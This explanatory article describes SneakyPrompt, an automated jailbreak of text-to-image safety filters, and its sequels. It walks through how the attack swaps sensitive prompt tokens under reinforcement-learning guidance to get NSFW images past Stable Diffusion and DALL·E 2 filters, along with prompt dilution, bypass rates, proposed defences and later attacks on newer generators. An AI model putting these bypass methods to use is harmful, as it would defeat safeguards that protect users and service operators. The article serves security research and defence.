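# Yuchen Yang and SneakyPrompt: testing the safety filters of AI image generators

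## Who Yuchen Yang is, and how image generators block unwanted images

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and DALL·E 2, from OpenAI, brought the technique to a wide public in 2022. Both could also produce sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing images that their makers did not want, known as NSFW ("not safe for work"). The usual remedy was a safety filter, which blocks a prompt or a finished image judged to be sensitive. Yuchen Yang is a computer security researcher who tested how well such filters work. With four co-authors, she built SneakyPrompt, an automated attack that got both models to return images their filters should have blocked.

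Yang earned her doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University under Yinzhi Cao, who works on the security of the web, smartphones and machine learning. While there, she also worked closely with Neil Gong at Duke University. Since July 2025 she has been a tenure-track assistant professor in the College of Information Sciences and Technology at Penn State, where her official biography lists her interests as computer security, privacy and trustworthy AI. Her stated goal is to help AI systems that respect society's values work smoothly in practical use. Cao's curriculum vitae (Cao, 2025) lists a 2021 paper on membership inference (working out whether a given record was in a model's training data), with Yang, Bo Hui and Haolin Yuan as equal first authors and Gong and Cao among the other authors. The same five people later wrote SneakyPrompt, so the group had worked on attacks on the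 privacy of machine learning before it studied image filters.

### From prompt to image

A text-to-image model has a text encoder and an image generator. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The embedding then guides the generator as it creates the image. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 are both diffusion models, which start from random noise and use a neural network to remove it little by little.

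Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe the stages of image generation in *Unsafe Diffusion*. Stable Diffusion starts with noise in the form of a list of numbers rather than a picture. The model uses the prompt's embedding to guide the conversion of this noise into an image embedding, which a decoder turns into pixels. DALL·E 2 has an extra stage before the decoder, in which a separate component converts the text embedding into an image embedding.

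Since the noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so a filter that inspects pictures may pass a prompt once and block it on the next try. The generator works from the prompt's embedding rather than its words. Even a string of tokens that makes no sense to a person has an embedding, and may produce a specific picture.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for texts and another for images, and the training pushed the embedding of each image towards the embedding of its own caption. Texts and images therefore share one space, and anyone with the model can score how well a text fits an image. The usual score is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *u* and *v*,

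cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles.

Qu and colleagues trace the models' ability to draw NSFW images to their training data. They estimate that between 3.46% and 5.80% of the training images were unsafe, depending on the model. The version of Stable Diffusion they studied was trained on 600 million image-text pairs, and in a set of that size even the lower share would come to more than 20 million images. A filter can block prompts or images, but it doesn't change what the model has learned from unsafe training images.

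### Where a filter can sit

The rules differed between services. DALL·E 2 blocked 11 categories of content, including hate, harassment, sexual content and self-harm, while Midjourney blocked images that went beyond a PG-13 film rating. It was much less clear how the companies enforced these rules. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, knew of no classification of safety filters, so they drew up their own, based on what each filter inspects.

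A text-based filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image. It may block prompts that contain words on a banned list, or prompts whose embeddings are close to those of banned words. It may also be a trained classifier. One open-source example, built on the small language model DistilBERT, was trained on NSFW Reddit posts to sort prompts into sensitive and non-sensitive. Because a text-based filter doesn't depend on the random noise used to generate the image, a given prompt gets the same result every time until somebody updates the filter.

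An image-based filter checks the picture after the model generates it. Another open-source classifier, for instance, labels each image "porn", "sexy" or "normal" and blocks the first two. Rewording a prompt can get past this kind of filter only if it also changes the picture.

Text-image-based filters use both text and images. Yang and colleagues give the filter that came with Stable Diffusion as their example. Its text is a fixed list of forbidden concepts, and the filter does not check the user's prompt. It therefore behaves much like an image-based filter, and the same prompt can be blocked on one run and allowed on another.

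Stability AI released the code of that filter without documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did:

- The model finishes an image, and CLIP's image encoder turns the image into an embedding.
- The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 stored embeddings, one for each sensitive concept.
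- Every concept has its own threshold. If the similarity exceeds the threshold for even one concept, the user gets a black image.

The filter blocks an image with embedding *e* if cos(*e*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ for any *i* from 1 to 17, where *c*ᵢ is the embedding of a concept and *t*ᵢ is its threshold. The method depends on CLIP's shared space, in which the embedding of a word like "nudity" should lie near the embeddings of pictures that show it. The filter also has three "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. If an image is close to any of these, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes it stricter.

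### What researchers had found by hand

The code contained the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of NSFW terms through CLIP and looking for matches, much as one would crack a weak password. They got 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity rather than violence or gore.

When Stable Diffusion's filter let a violent image through, it was working as designed. A figure for how often "NSFW" images pass a filter therefore means little unless we know which kinds of image the filter was meant to catch.

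Sexual images also got past the filter, through a technique that Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution. A single embedding represents the whole picture, so if the prompt asks for plenty of harmless detail besides the forbidden content, the picture's embedding moves away from that of the forbidden concept, and their similarity may fall below the threshold. One diluted prompt passed about half the time. The filter also blocked harmless pictures. It stopped 8 of 15 attempts to generate Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. These numbers are small, and the researchers said their evaluation was not exhaustive, but both errors follow from the filter's design, which makes them more believable than the counts alone would.

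Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to avoid showing users explicit content. The researchers considered this reason valid but insufficient, because other developers who built the filter into their products could not tell what it covered. They also suspected that removing sensitive images from the training data would be more effective than any output filter.

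Qu and colleagues asked how much unsafe material the models produce when someone tries to get it. They drew prompts from two sources of text written by real people. They searched 13 million posts on the message board 4chan for sentences structured like image captions, and kept the 2,470 that an automatic scorer rated as highly toxic. They took another 1,577 prompts from Lexica, a website that stores images made with Stable Diffusion along with their prompts, by searching for 34 keywords from OpenAI's content policy. They also added a set of prompts built on a template, and a set of ordinary captions for comparison.

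Across four models, 14.56% of the images were unsafe; for Stable Diffusion alone, the figure was 18.92%. Neither number measures the risk in everyday use, because three of the four prompt sets were meant to provoke unsafe images, and the fourth, a harmless set, lowers the average. Qu and colleagues also trained their own image classifier, which beat Stable Diffusion's built-in filter by 0.15 in accuracy and by 0.26 in recall, the share of unsafe images that a filter catches. This is good evidence that the built-in filter was weak for its time, at least under their broader definition of "unsafe", which covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images as well as sexual ones.

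*AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images* (Koltermann, 2023), an article from the German research centre CISPA, where Qu works, lists DALL·E 2 among the models in the study. Qu and colleagues actually used an open replica, because OpenAI had not released the model itself. Rando and colleagues had studied only Stable Diffusion, so neither group had measured the filter of a commercial service whose workings were secret.

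### The gap, and the paper that set out to fill it

Such services are closed-box, meaning that users can send prompts and see results but cannot look inside the model or its filter. Yang and colleagues tried the hand-made prompts from both earlier studies on DALL·E 2, and none got through. This might mean that OpenAI's filter was strong, or equally that the prompts suited a different system. Telling these explanations apart requires a search that adapts to the filter being tested, which a fixed set of prompts cannot do.

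Programs called TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE could already alter words in a text automatically until a classifier mislabeled it. Yang and colleagues saw several problems with using them on image generators. Because the programs are designed only to cause a wrong label, an altered prompt may pass the filter but produce a picture that no longer shows what the original prompt asked for. They can also take many attempts, and services often charge for each one. A prompt that works once may fail the next time, when the model starts from different noise. Maus and colleagues had automated the search for strange prompts that produce a chosen type of image, but without a filter to get past.

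SneakyPrompt was designed to find a prompt that passes the filter, check that the image still resembles what the blocked prompt described, and use few attempts. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which choices that earn a higher score become more likely. Yang and colleagues call it the first automated attack framework for this purpose. Given how Maus and colleagues had set up their search, the claim seems fair as long as it is limited to attacks on safety filters. The attack got images past DALL·E 2's filter.

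Yang and colleagues first posted the paper on 20 May 2023 as *SneakyPrompt: Evaluating Robustness of Text-to-image Generative Models' Safety Filters*. Qu and colleagues posted theirs three days later, so the first version of SneakyPrompt discusses only Rando and colleagues as close earlier work, and a later version adds Qu and colleagues as "concurrent". By 10 November 2023, Yang and colleagues had retitled the paper *SneakyPrompt: Jailbreaking Text-to-image Generative Models*. "Jailbreaking" is the common word for getting an AI system past its restrictions.

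Yang and colleagues had also redesigned the learning method, and some of the results changed. In the first version, the hand-made prompts of Rando and colleagues passed Stable Diffusion's filter 23.51% of the time; in the November version, they passed 33.30% of the time. Anyone who quotes a figure should therefore check which version it comes from. Press accounts need checking too. A student newspaper's summary from December, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *SneakyPrompt* (2023), puts the two titles in the wrong order and names DALL·E 3 as a target, though the paper's experiments used DALL·E 2.

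Every version lists the same authors: Yang, Hui, Yuan and Cao of Johns Hopkins, and Gong of Duke. IEEE (2024), the engineers' association that runs the Symposium on Security and Privacy, published the paper in its proceedings under the second title, in a session called "LLMs and Security". According to the symposium's *Agenda* (2024), that session took place in San Francisco on 20 May 2024, exactly a year after the first version appeared.

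## What SneakyPrompt did and what its experiments found

SneakyPrompt works because a filter and an image generator process a prompt differently. If someone replaces a banned word with a string of letters that isn't on a keyword filter's list, the filter lets the prompt through. The generator works from the prompt's embedding, which may still be close to the original's, and in that case the picture comes out much the same. Trained classifiers have similar gaps, because no classifier matches the generator on every possible prompt.

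Yang and colleagues picture prompts with roughly the same sensitive meaning as a ball in embedding space. The filter's decision boundary, which separates what it blocks from what it passes, cuts through the ball, and the attack looks for a prompt in the part that the filter passes. This is an intuition rather than a result, and it fits text-based filters best, because with a filter that inspects pictures, the random noise blurs the boundary between prompts.

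### Adversarial prompts

Write *M*(*p*) for the image that a model *M* makes from a prompt *p*, and *F*(*M*, *p*) for the filter's verdict: 1 if it blocks, 0 if it passes. Take a target prompt *p*ₜ that the filter blocks, so that *F*(*M*, *p*ₜ) = 1. Another prompt *p*ₐ is adversarial relative to *p*ₜ if

*F*(*M*, *p*ₐ) = 0, and *M*(*p*ₐ) shows similar content to *M*(*p*ₜ).

A prompt doesn't qualify if it gets past the filter but produces a harmless picture, or if it rewords a prompt that the filter would have passed anyway.

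An attacker can't check the second condition directly, because the filter blocks *M*(*p*ₜ). SneakyPrompt therefore compares the new image with the text of the blocked prompt, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

### The search

The program first picks out the words in the blocked prompt that are most likely to have triggered the filter. It replaces only those words with other tokens and sends the result to the model. If the model returns no image, or a black one, the program tries other tokens. Otherwise, CLIP scores how well the image matches the original prompt. The search ends when the score is high enough or when the program reaches its query limit, in which case it keeps the best prompt it has found.

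SneakyPrompt uses reinforcement learning to choose which tokens to try. A small neural network gives every possible replacement a probability. A prompt that passes the filter receives its similarity score as a reward, and a blocked prompt receives a penalty that grows as the search goes on. After each result, the program adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely and blocked ones less likely. Random search ignores this feedback and draws equally from all combinations. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so even two replacement tokens allow about 2.4 billion combinations.

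Yang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a harmless example, a filter that blocks pictures of cats and dogs. One blocked prompt in the May 2023 version of their paper begins "The dog's wet nose nuzzled its owner's hand". SneakyPrompt replaced only the word for the animal with a string of letters that means nothing in English, and got a picture past the filter after two queries. The rest of the sentence probably helped, since a wet nose and an owner still suggest a dog.

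Besides access to the model, the attacker needs a text encoder on their own computer. DALL·E 2's encoder is secret, so the team used an open one from the CLIP family. Using a different encoder from the model's own seems to make little difference. On Stable Diffusion, whose encoder is public, the team tried both the exact encoder and a different one. The search took about 9.5 queries either way, although the exact encoder gave images somewhat closer to the target.

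A small drop in score can be enough to get a prompt past Stable Diffusion's original filter. Yang and colleagues rescaled each filter's output to run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as sensitive. The target prompts averaged 0.546 and the adversarial prompts 0.441, a fall of 19% that took the average from just above the limit to just below it. With the filter switched off, images made from the target prompts had an average similarity of 0.298 to the text of those prompts. Images made from the adversarial prompts averaged 0.289 against the same text, which is 3% lower.

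The other trained filters gave similar results, with adversarial prompts averaging between 0.411 and 0.482, just under the limit. A stricter limit would probably have caught many of them, but it would also have blocked more harmless pictures. The similarity figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the search selects prompts by CLIP similarity and high final scores partly reflect that selection.

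### The experiments

The team used GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT, to write 200 NSFW prompts and another 100 about cats and dogs. They ran Stable Diffusion on their own machines with six filters, one at a time, and accessed DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's public API. They measured two rates for each filter. The one-time bypass rate is the share of searched prompts that passed the filter when first found. The re-use bypass rate is the share of repeat uses of successful prompts that passed again.

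| Filter | What it checks | Unmodified prompts blocked | One-time bypass rate | Average queries | Re-use bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's original | Image, against fixed concepts | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Image classifier | Image | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
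| Classifier using CLIP embeddings | Image | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Cat-and-dog classifier | Image | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| DALL·E 2's own | Unknown | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

Across the six filters on Stable Diffusion, SneakyPrompt's one-time bypass rate averaged 96.37%, with an average of 14.68 queries. Without the cat-and-dog filter, the averages were 95.8% and 14.2 queries.

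A one-time rate of 100% is less impressive against a filter that inspects images, because the search keeps trying and every try starts from fresh noise. If an unchanged prompt had a 30% chance of passing on any one run, it would pass at least once in ten runs 97% of the time. Random search and the older program TextBugger also reached 100% against Stable Diffusion's original filter. The methods differed much more in the number of queries and in re-use. TextBugger took 41.45 queries and its prompts passed again 38.65% of the time, compared with 9.51 queries and 69.35% for SneakyPrompt. The hand-made prompts of Qu and colleagues passed 41.17% of the time.

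Random search needed about 1,094 queries against the same filter, roughly 115 times as many as the learning method. Yang and colleagues credit the difference both to learning and to the learning method's rules for stopping early, for instance when its rewards stopped changing. They don't measure the two effects separately. The network starts afresh for each prompt and gets fewer than ten results on average, which isn't much to learn from. However, its images were closer to the target than those from random search, so the method didn't save queries simply by stopping sooner and accepting worse images.

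A variant of SneakyPrompt reduced the number of queries further, to an average of 2.18, by comparing the text of the candidate prompt with that of the target prompt on the attacker's own computer before sending anything to the model. However, the re-use rate fell to 55.25%, and the images matched the target less closely.

The 63% in the table means that Stable Diffusion's original filter passed more than a third of the prompts before anyone had altered them. This is probably because the filter covers only sexual concepts, as Rando and colleagues had found, while the 200 prompts also covered violent and disturbing scenes. By the paper's definition, a prompt that the filter passes has no adversarial version. Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether such prompts count towards the 100% bypass rate. If they do, some of the reported bypasses started from prompts that the filter hadn't blocked.

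DALL·E 2 was the harder case. Its filter blocked every unmodified prompt, but SneakyPrompt got 57.15% through, with an average of 24.49 queries. TextBugger got 1% through, and the other earlier methods got 0%. The team ran the older text-altering programs with default settings, so tuning might improve their results, but it probably doesn't explain so large a gap. The exact rate is less certain, because 57.15% of the 200 prompts would be 114.3 prompts. The figure must be an average over several runs or be based on some other total.

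### Did the images stay harmful?

Passing a filter doesn't prove that the picture is harmful. In the May version, Yang and colleagues counted a bypass only if the image also kept its NSFW content (or its cat or dog). The November version drops that condition from the definition but reports the same rates for SneakyPrompt. The final paper's bypass rate alone therefore doesn't show how many of the images a person would call NSFW.

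Even an unfiltered model often fails to draw what a harmful prompt asks for. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts that had produced harmful images on newer models. They ran these prompts without a filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version in Yang's experiments, making two images per prompt and using an automatic detector to look for the specific harmful content. On average across 14 categories, 79% of prompts gave at least one harmful image. The figure was 97.6% for explicit pornography and 67.6% for bloody scenes. This measure tests an attack better than a bypass rate does, because it counts harmful images rather than prompts that get past a filter.

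Yang and colleagues did check content in another way, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A neural network called Inception turns each image into an embedding. For each set, FID takes the average embedding *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how the embeddings spread around that average. The distance is

FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁^½ *Σ*₂ *Σ*₁^½)^½),

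where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same average and the same spread have a distance of 0. The main comparison set, the "target" images, consisted of 1,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the NSFW prompts without a filter. A second set held about 40,000 real NSFW images.

This indirect measure compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular image matches its prompt, or what share of the images are harmful. It also needs a lot of data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that the bias of the usual estimate can grow with the square of the embedding's length, and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of images. The standard sample size is 50,000 images. A set of 1,000 is smaller than even the length of the usual Inception embedding, which is 2,048 numbers.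 Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias also differs from model to model, so using equal numbers of images doesn't solve the problem. Small differences in SneakyPrompt's FID scores therefore mean little, though large ones may be informative.

Yang and colleagues report that every successful prompt passed DALL·E 2's filter again on re-use, "with NSFW images generated". But the FID to the target images rose from 164 for the first images to 225 for those from the re-used prompts. Some distance is expected because the target images came from Stable Diffusion, but the change of model can't explain the rise, since DALL·E 2 made both the first and the later images.

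The distance to real NSFW images rose too, from 187 to 243. On this measure, the unfiltered target images scored 113, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. As a set, the images from the re-used prompts therefore scored closer to the cats and dogs than to the unfiltered NSFW pictures. Many may still have been NSFW, and a smaller set of images could have inflated the score. The 100% pass rate is good evidence that the prompts kept passing the filter, but much weaker evidence that the pictures kept their content.

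Given the 100% re-use rate, OpenAI's check on the prompt text most likely did most of the blocking in these tests. On Stable Diffusion, only the two filters that check the prompt had a re-use rate of 100%, while those that check the picture ranged from 59% to 72%. Rando and colleagues had also already noted that DALL·E filtered prompts.

Such a result lasts only until the company changes the filter. PetaPixel's news article *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts* (November 2023) reports that the site's staff entered two of the published nonsense words into DALL·E and got no NSFW images. They seem to have tried the words alone rather than in full prompts. This spot check doesn't contradict the experiment, but it is a reason not to expect the 100% result to last.

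### Filter size and the reviewers' concern

Yang and colleagues also conclude that larger filters are more robust on every measure, for both first use and re-use, but their own table doesn't support this. The text classifier, with 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was the largest filter of known size and had the lowest one-time bypass rate on Stable Diffusion, but its re-use bypass rate was 100%. The classifier that uses CLIP embeddings took more queries to get past than an image classifier with ten times as many parameters, although the smaller classifier's count leaves out CLIP itself, which does much of the processing. The six filters also differ in type, training data and what they inspect, so the effect of size can't be isolated. The same problem applies to the team's claim that combining text and image makes a filter stronger, which rests on two pairs of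 filters.

In the review published with the paper, the symposium's reviewers accepted it as a valuable step and a useful tool for other researchers, but noted that DALL·E 2 was the only closed-box filter tested, so the attack's wider reach was unproven. Yang and colleagues agreed that more tests would strengthen the paper, but said that many other services had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much. They said they would look for funding and for partners with access. Their explanation is fair, but the evidence on commercial filters still comes from one service.

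### Defences the team proposed

The May version has the fullest list of defences. The simplest was to reject any prompt containing words not found in a dictionary. The team called this naive and warned that an attacker could restrict the search to real words. By November they had tested this by limiting SneakyPrompt to 10,000 common English words. Against Stable Diffusion's original filter, the one-time rate stayed at 100%, the re-use rate fell from 69.35% to 65.51%, and the search took about three more queries. The dictionary check did lower the one-time rate of TextBugger, which often works by misspelling words, from 100% to 36.38%.

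Another suggestion was to check the embedding of each token separately instead of the whole sentence, so that harmless words couldn't hide a sensitive one. Yang and colleagues expected this to stop SneakyPrompt, but didn't test it. It might work on an invented word whose embedding is close to that of a banned word. It seems less likely to work on ordinary English words that take on a sensitive meaning only in combination, which the November experiments searched for.

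They also proposed adversarial training, which adds adversarial prompts to the examples a filter learns from. They conceded that an attacker could then search for new prompts that the retrained filter misses. Each round might still make the search longer, and so more expensive.

The last proposal was concept removal, which changes the model so that it can't draw the content. In the May version, Yang and colleagues suggest doing this by censoring the training data, and warn that people could still describe a missing concept in other words. In the final version, they add that SneakyPrompt would also apply to a model with this built-in safeguard, because the attack needs only closed-box access. They report no experiment on this, and the case differs from the ones they tested because a model that has lost a concept draws something else instead of refusing the prompt. The search would have only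 the similarity score to guide it, and if the model really can't draw the content, no choice of words will raise that score very far.

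## How companies, the press and later researchers responded

### Disclosure

Yang and colleagues told OpenAI and Stability AI about the attack. According to the later version of their paper, OpenAI didn't reply, while Stability AI wanted to work with them on better filters.

Press reports later said that OpenAI had updated its models, which is consistent with PetaPixel's failed attempt on 2 November 2023 to get explicit pictures from two of the published nonsense words. But this doesn't show that the researchers' message prompted the change, because the version of the paper posted in May had printed one such word in its main text. OpenAI could have found the word there and blocked it at any time in the more than five months before PetaPixel's test.

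Blocking the published words wouldn't have solved the underlying problem, because an automated search had found them and could look for others as long as the filter and the generator still processed prompts differently. To find out whether OpenAI had done more than block known words, someone would have had to run the search again on the updated service.

People can download Stable Diffusion and run it themselves, so Stability AI could put a better filter into new releases but not into copies already on other people's computers. Anyone with such a copy can switch its filter off and doesn't need SneakyPrompt. The attack therefore matters mainly for services that run a model on their own servers and decide what users may see.

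### Releasing the code but not the prompts

Yang and colleagues published their code with the first version of the paper but limited access to the explicit prompts. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) describe the terms in *RISE*, a study by the company White Circle of newer image generators. The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. The 200 NSFW prompts are for research only, and recipients may not share them.

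The main argument for releasing the code is that it helps defenders. A company can test its own filter with SneakyPrompt before an outsider does, and other researchers can check the results, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did three years later. The code also offered little to people who only wanted explicit pictures, since they could already run Stable Diffusion without a filter.

The argument against releasing the code is that anyone who runs it can produce new working prompts. Withholding the 200 prompts does little to prevent this, since GPT-3.5 wrote them and an attacker could have a language model write similar ones. The search also needed only about 25 queries per prompt on DALL·E 2.

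Restricting access makes more sense for prompts that have already passed a filter. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who reuses such prompts from other people to avoid the search and its cost. In their tests, these prompts always passed DALL·E 2's filter again, so a published list would have been useful to people with no technical skill. But a company can quickly block every prompt on a public list, while the code can keep finding new ones.

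The team published some of its explicit material. Besides the word in the main text, the May version had an appendix of NSFW images that had passed DALL·E 2's filter. PetaPixel later printed two of the nonsense words for a much larger audience. Releasing the code still seems defensible, because people could easily get unfiltered images elsewhere. Printing a working word is harder to justify, because a harmless example explains the method just as well and the paper already had several.

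Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle chose to withhold more. They say they will release their testing software and some of their scoring criteria, but not their final prompts or unsafe images. They also say they coordinate with the affected companies before publication.

### Press coverage and its mistakes

The press began covering SneakyPrompt in November 2023, almost six months after the paper first appeared. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on the research, *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), is dated 1 November. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the weakness lets "anyone" produce harmful content. That is roughly true of someone who copies a working prompt, but finding a new one requires the code, a text encoder and access to the service.

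The OECD entry also treats the making of these images as a harm in itself. The images came from a controlled experiment, so the research is better described as a warning about possible harm. The OECD says the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

Several outlets misreported which systems the researchers tested. SoS-VO's *AI Art Generators Can Be Fooled Into Making NSFW Images*, a summary of a report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the targets as "DALL-E 2 and Midjourney". The technology site MSPoweruser also names Midjourney, in *What is SneakyPrompt, an algorithm to trick GenAIs into producing NSFW cotent* (the misspelling is in the title). Yang and colleagues ran no experiments on Midjourney. They mention it as an example of a text-to-image model and describe its content rules, which may be where the mistake began.

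MSPoweruser also wrongly presented two invented words from the paper as substitutes for words in a prompt about a naked man. In the paper, both words stand for "cat" and come from the harmless cat-and-dog demonstration. Readers who tried the example would have been more likely to get a picture of a cat than an explicit image.

The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, which described Yang as a third-year doctoral student, mistakenly named DALL·E 3. This error matters more than the others because DALL·E 3 is a different system, and the attack later failed on it.

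### SneakyPrompt as a standard test

Later researchers used SneakyPrompt as a benchmark for their own methods. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), a paper on a rival attack, describes SneakyPrompt as the most recent and advanced of the methods that replace individual words. But it argues that swapping in meaningless words often makes a prompt look unnatural, which makes it easier for a detection system to spot.

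The objection is fair for invented words, which a dictionary check would catch. It is weaker against the variant that uses only common English words, which did almost as well on Stable Diffusion's original filter. Even then, an ordinary word in an odd place can make a sentence improbable, which a language model can measure. But people also type names, slang, misspellings and strings of keywords into image generators, so a filter that blocked every improbable prompt would block many harmless ones.

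*GuardT2I* (2024), a defence by Yijun Yang and colleagues (a different Yang), avoids this problem by checking what the generator will make of the prompt. It works in three steps:

- The image generator's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, as usual.
- A language model translates the embedding back into ordinary words. A harmless prompt should come back much as the user wrote it, while an invented word with a sensitive meaning should come back as something close to the word it replaced.
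- The system blocks the prompt if the translation contains banned terms, or if it differs too much from what the user typed.

GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the same embedding that the generator uses into ordinary text, so invented words do little to hide a prompt's meaning. In tests on several kinds of adversarial prompt, including SneakyPrompt's, it did better than the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft. Its success depends on the translation, however, and an attacker could look for prompts that the language model translates wrongly.

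Yang's own later research also uses SneakyPrompt as a baseline. For example, *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) tests it against filters and against a model altered to resist unsafe requests.

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the published code on two systems. One was Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that steers each picture away from unsafe content while generating it. They report a success rate of 100%, which they say matches the original result, but the original 100% figures came from ordinary Stable Diffusion with a separate filter. The new result is some evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim that the attack also works on models with built-in safeguards, though it relies on the attack's own measure of success.

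The other system was DALL·E 3, where SneakyPrompt's success rate was 0% according to both an automatic nudity detector and human judgement. If the team ran all of the roughly 200 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, far below the 57.15% reported for DALL·E 2. Kharlapenko and colleagues also reproduced two later attacks, which succeeded 96% and 92% of the time on open models but 0% of the time on DALL·E 3. One likely reason is that OpenAI's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before DALL·E 3 receives it, which could remove carefully chosen wording.

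### How researchers decide that an attack worked

Some later attacks have much higher reported success rates on DALL·E 3. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, raised the chance of getting an NSFW image from 0 to over 50%. Kharlapenko and colleagues argue that poor automatic detectors inflate many such figures. They didn't rerun Xie and colleagues' attack, so their criticism may not apply to it.

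Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the detectors against human labels for about 1,300 images. The labellers judged 53 of the 189 DALL·E 3 images in the nudity set to be explicit. NudeNet, a widely used detector, caught only 8% of these, or about four. Another detector, InternVL2, caught 79%, but only 35% of the images it flagged were explicit. An attack guided by NudeNet would therefore miss most of its successes, and one guided by InternVL2 could record a high success rate while producing harmless images.

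Stable Diffusion's original filter, which Yang's team had attacked, caught 11% of the explicit DALL·E 3 images and 73% of explicit images from another service, Leonardo.ai. The DALL·E 3 images had already passed OpenAI's own checks, so they were probably harder to catch.

The choice of detector explains only part of the gap between reported and corrected rates. For one earlier attack, Kharlapenko and colleagues compare a success rate of 52% under NudeNet with 0.3% under their own scoring. The first is a share of prompts (17 of 33), while the second is a share of images (3 of 990). If the three images came from three different prompts, the corrected rate would be 9% of prompts, still a large drop from 52% but much smaller than the drop to 0.3%.

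Their own labels also have weaknesses. The labellers belonged to the research team and had little written guidance. Their agreement was measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored between 0.46 and 0.57 on nudity, and even lower on violence, self-injury, suicide and hate. Even so, having several people look at each picture is a better test of harm than a bypass rate or an FID score.

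### Image generators in 2026

OpenAI's April 2026 system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, describes classifiers that screen the written request before generation, others that screen any image the user uploads, and a check of the finished picture. This combines what Yang's team had called text-based and image-based filters, so a picture can still be blocked after its prompt passes the first check.

People still found ways around these checks. On 18 June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security startup, had used a simple prompt to get the latest public version of ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent images. Capital FM reprinted the story as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and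 added safeguards against that type of prompt.

Mindgard's researchers said that small changes to the prompt could still produce disturbing images, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). Rumman Chowdhury, who studies the accountability of AI systems, called the situation a "cat-and-mouse game". OpenAI's fix, like the one in 2023, dealt with a known kind of prompt, and it is unclear how many other kinds would work.

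In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Mindgard said the prompt had produced images of nude women and bloody body parts. When Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused, and SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios. Both findings show that the safeguards could fail, but neither shows how often. Grok's refusals suggest that results varied between attempts or SpaceXAI had changed something.

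Kharlapenko and colleagues report success rates for their own attack on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. They tried each prompt three times and counted it as a success if at least one image broke the rules. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded.

| System | Nudity | Graphic violence | Self-injury | Hate | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 32.9% | 10.1% |
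| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 19.1% | 11.2% | 31.0% | 7.4% |

The nudity figures are the most reliable because people checked the successes, as they also did for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The researchers estimated the other figures by multiplying the share of prompts that an AI judge counted as successful by the judge's precision, the share of flagged images that human labellers also considered violations. For violence on GPT-Image-2, the calculation was 38.1% × 0.50 = 19.1%. The researchers also used a different model to write the prompts for violence and self-injury on DALL·E 3, so those two figures aren't directly comparable with the rest.

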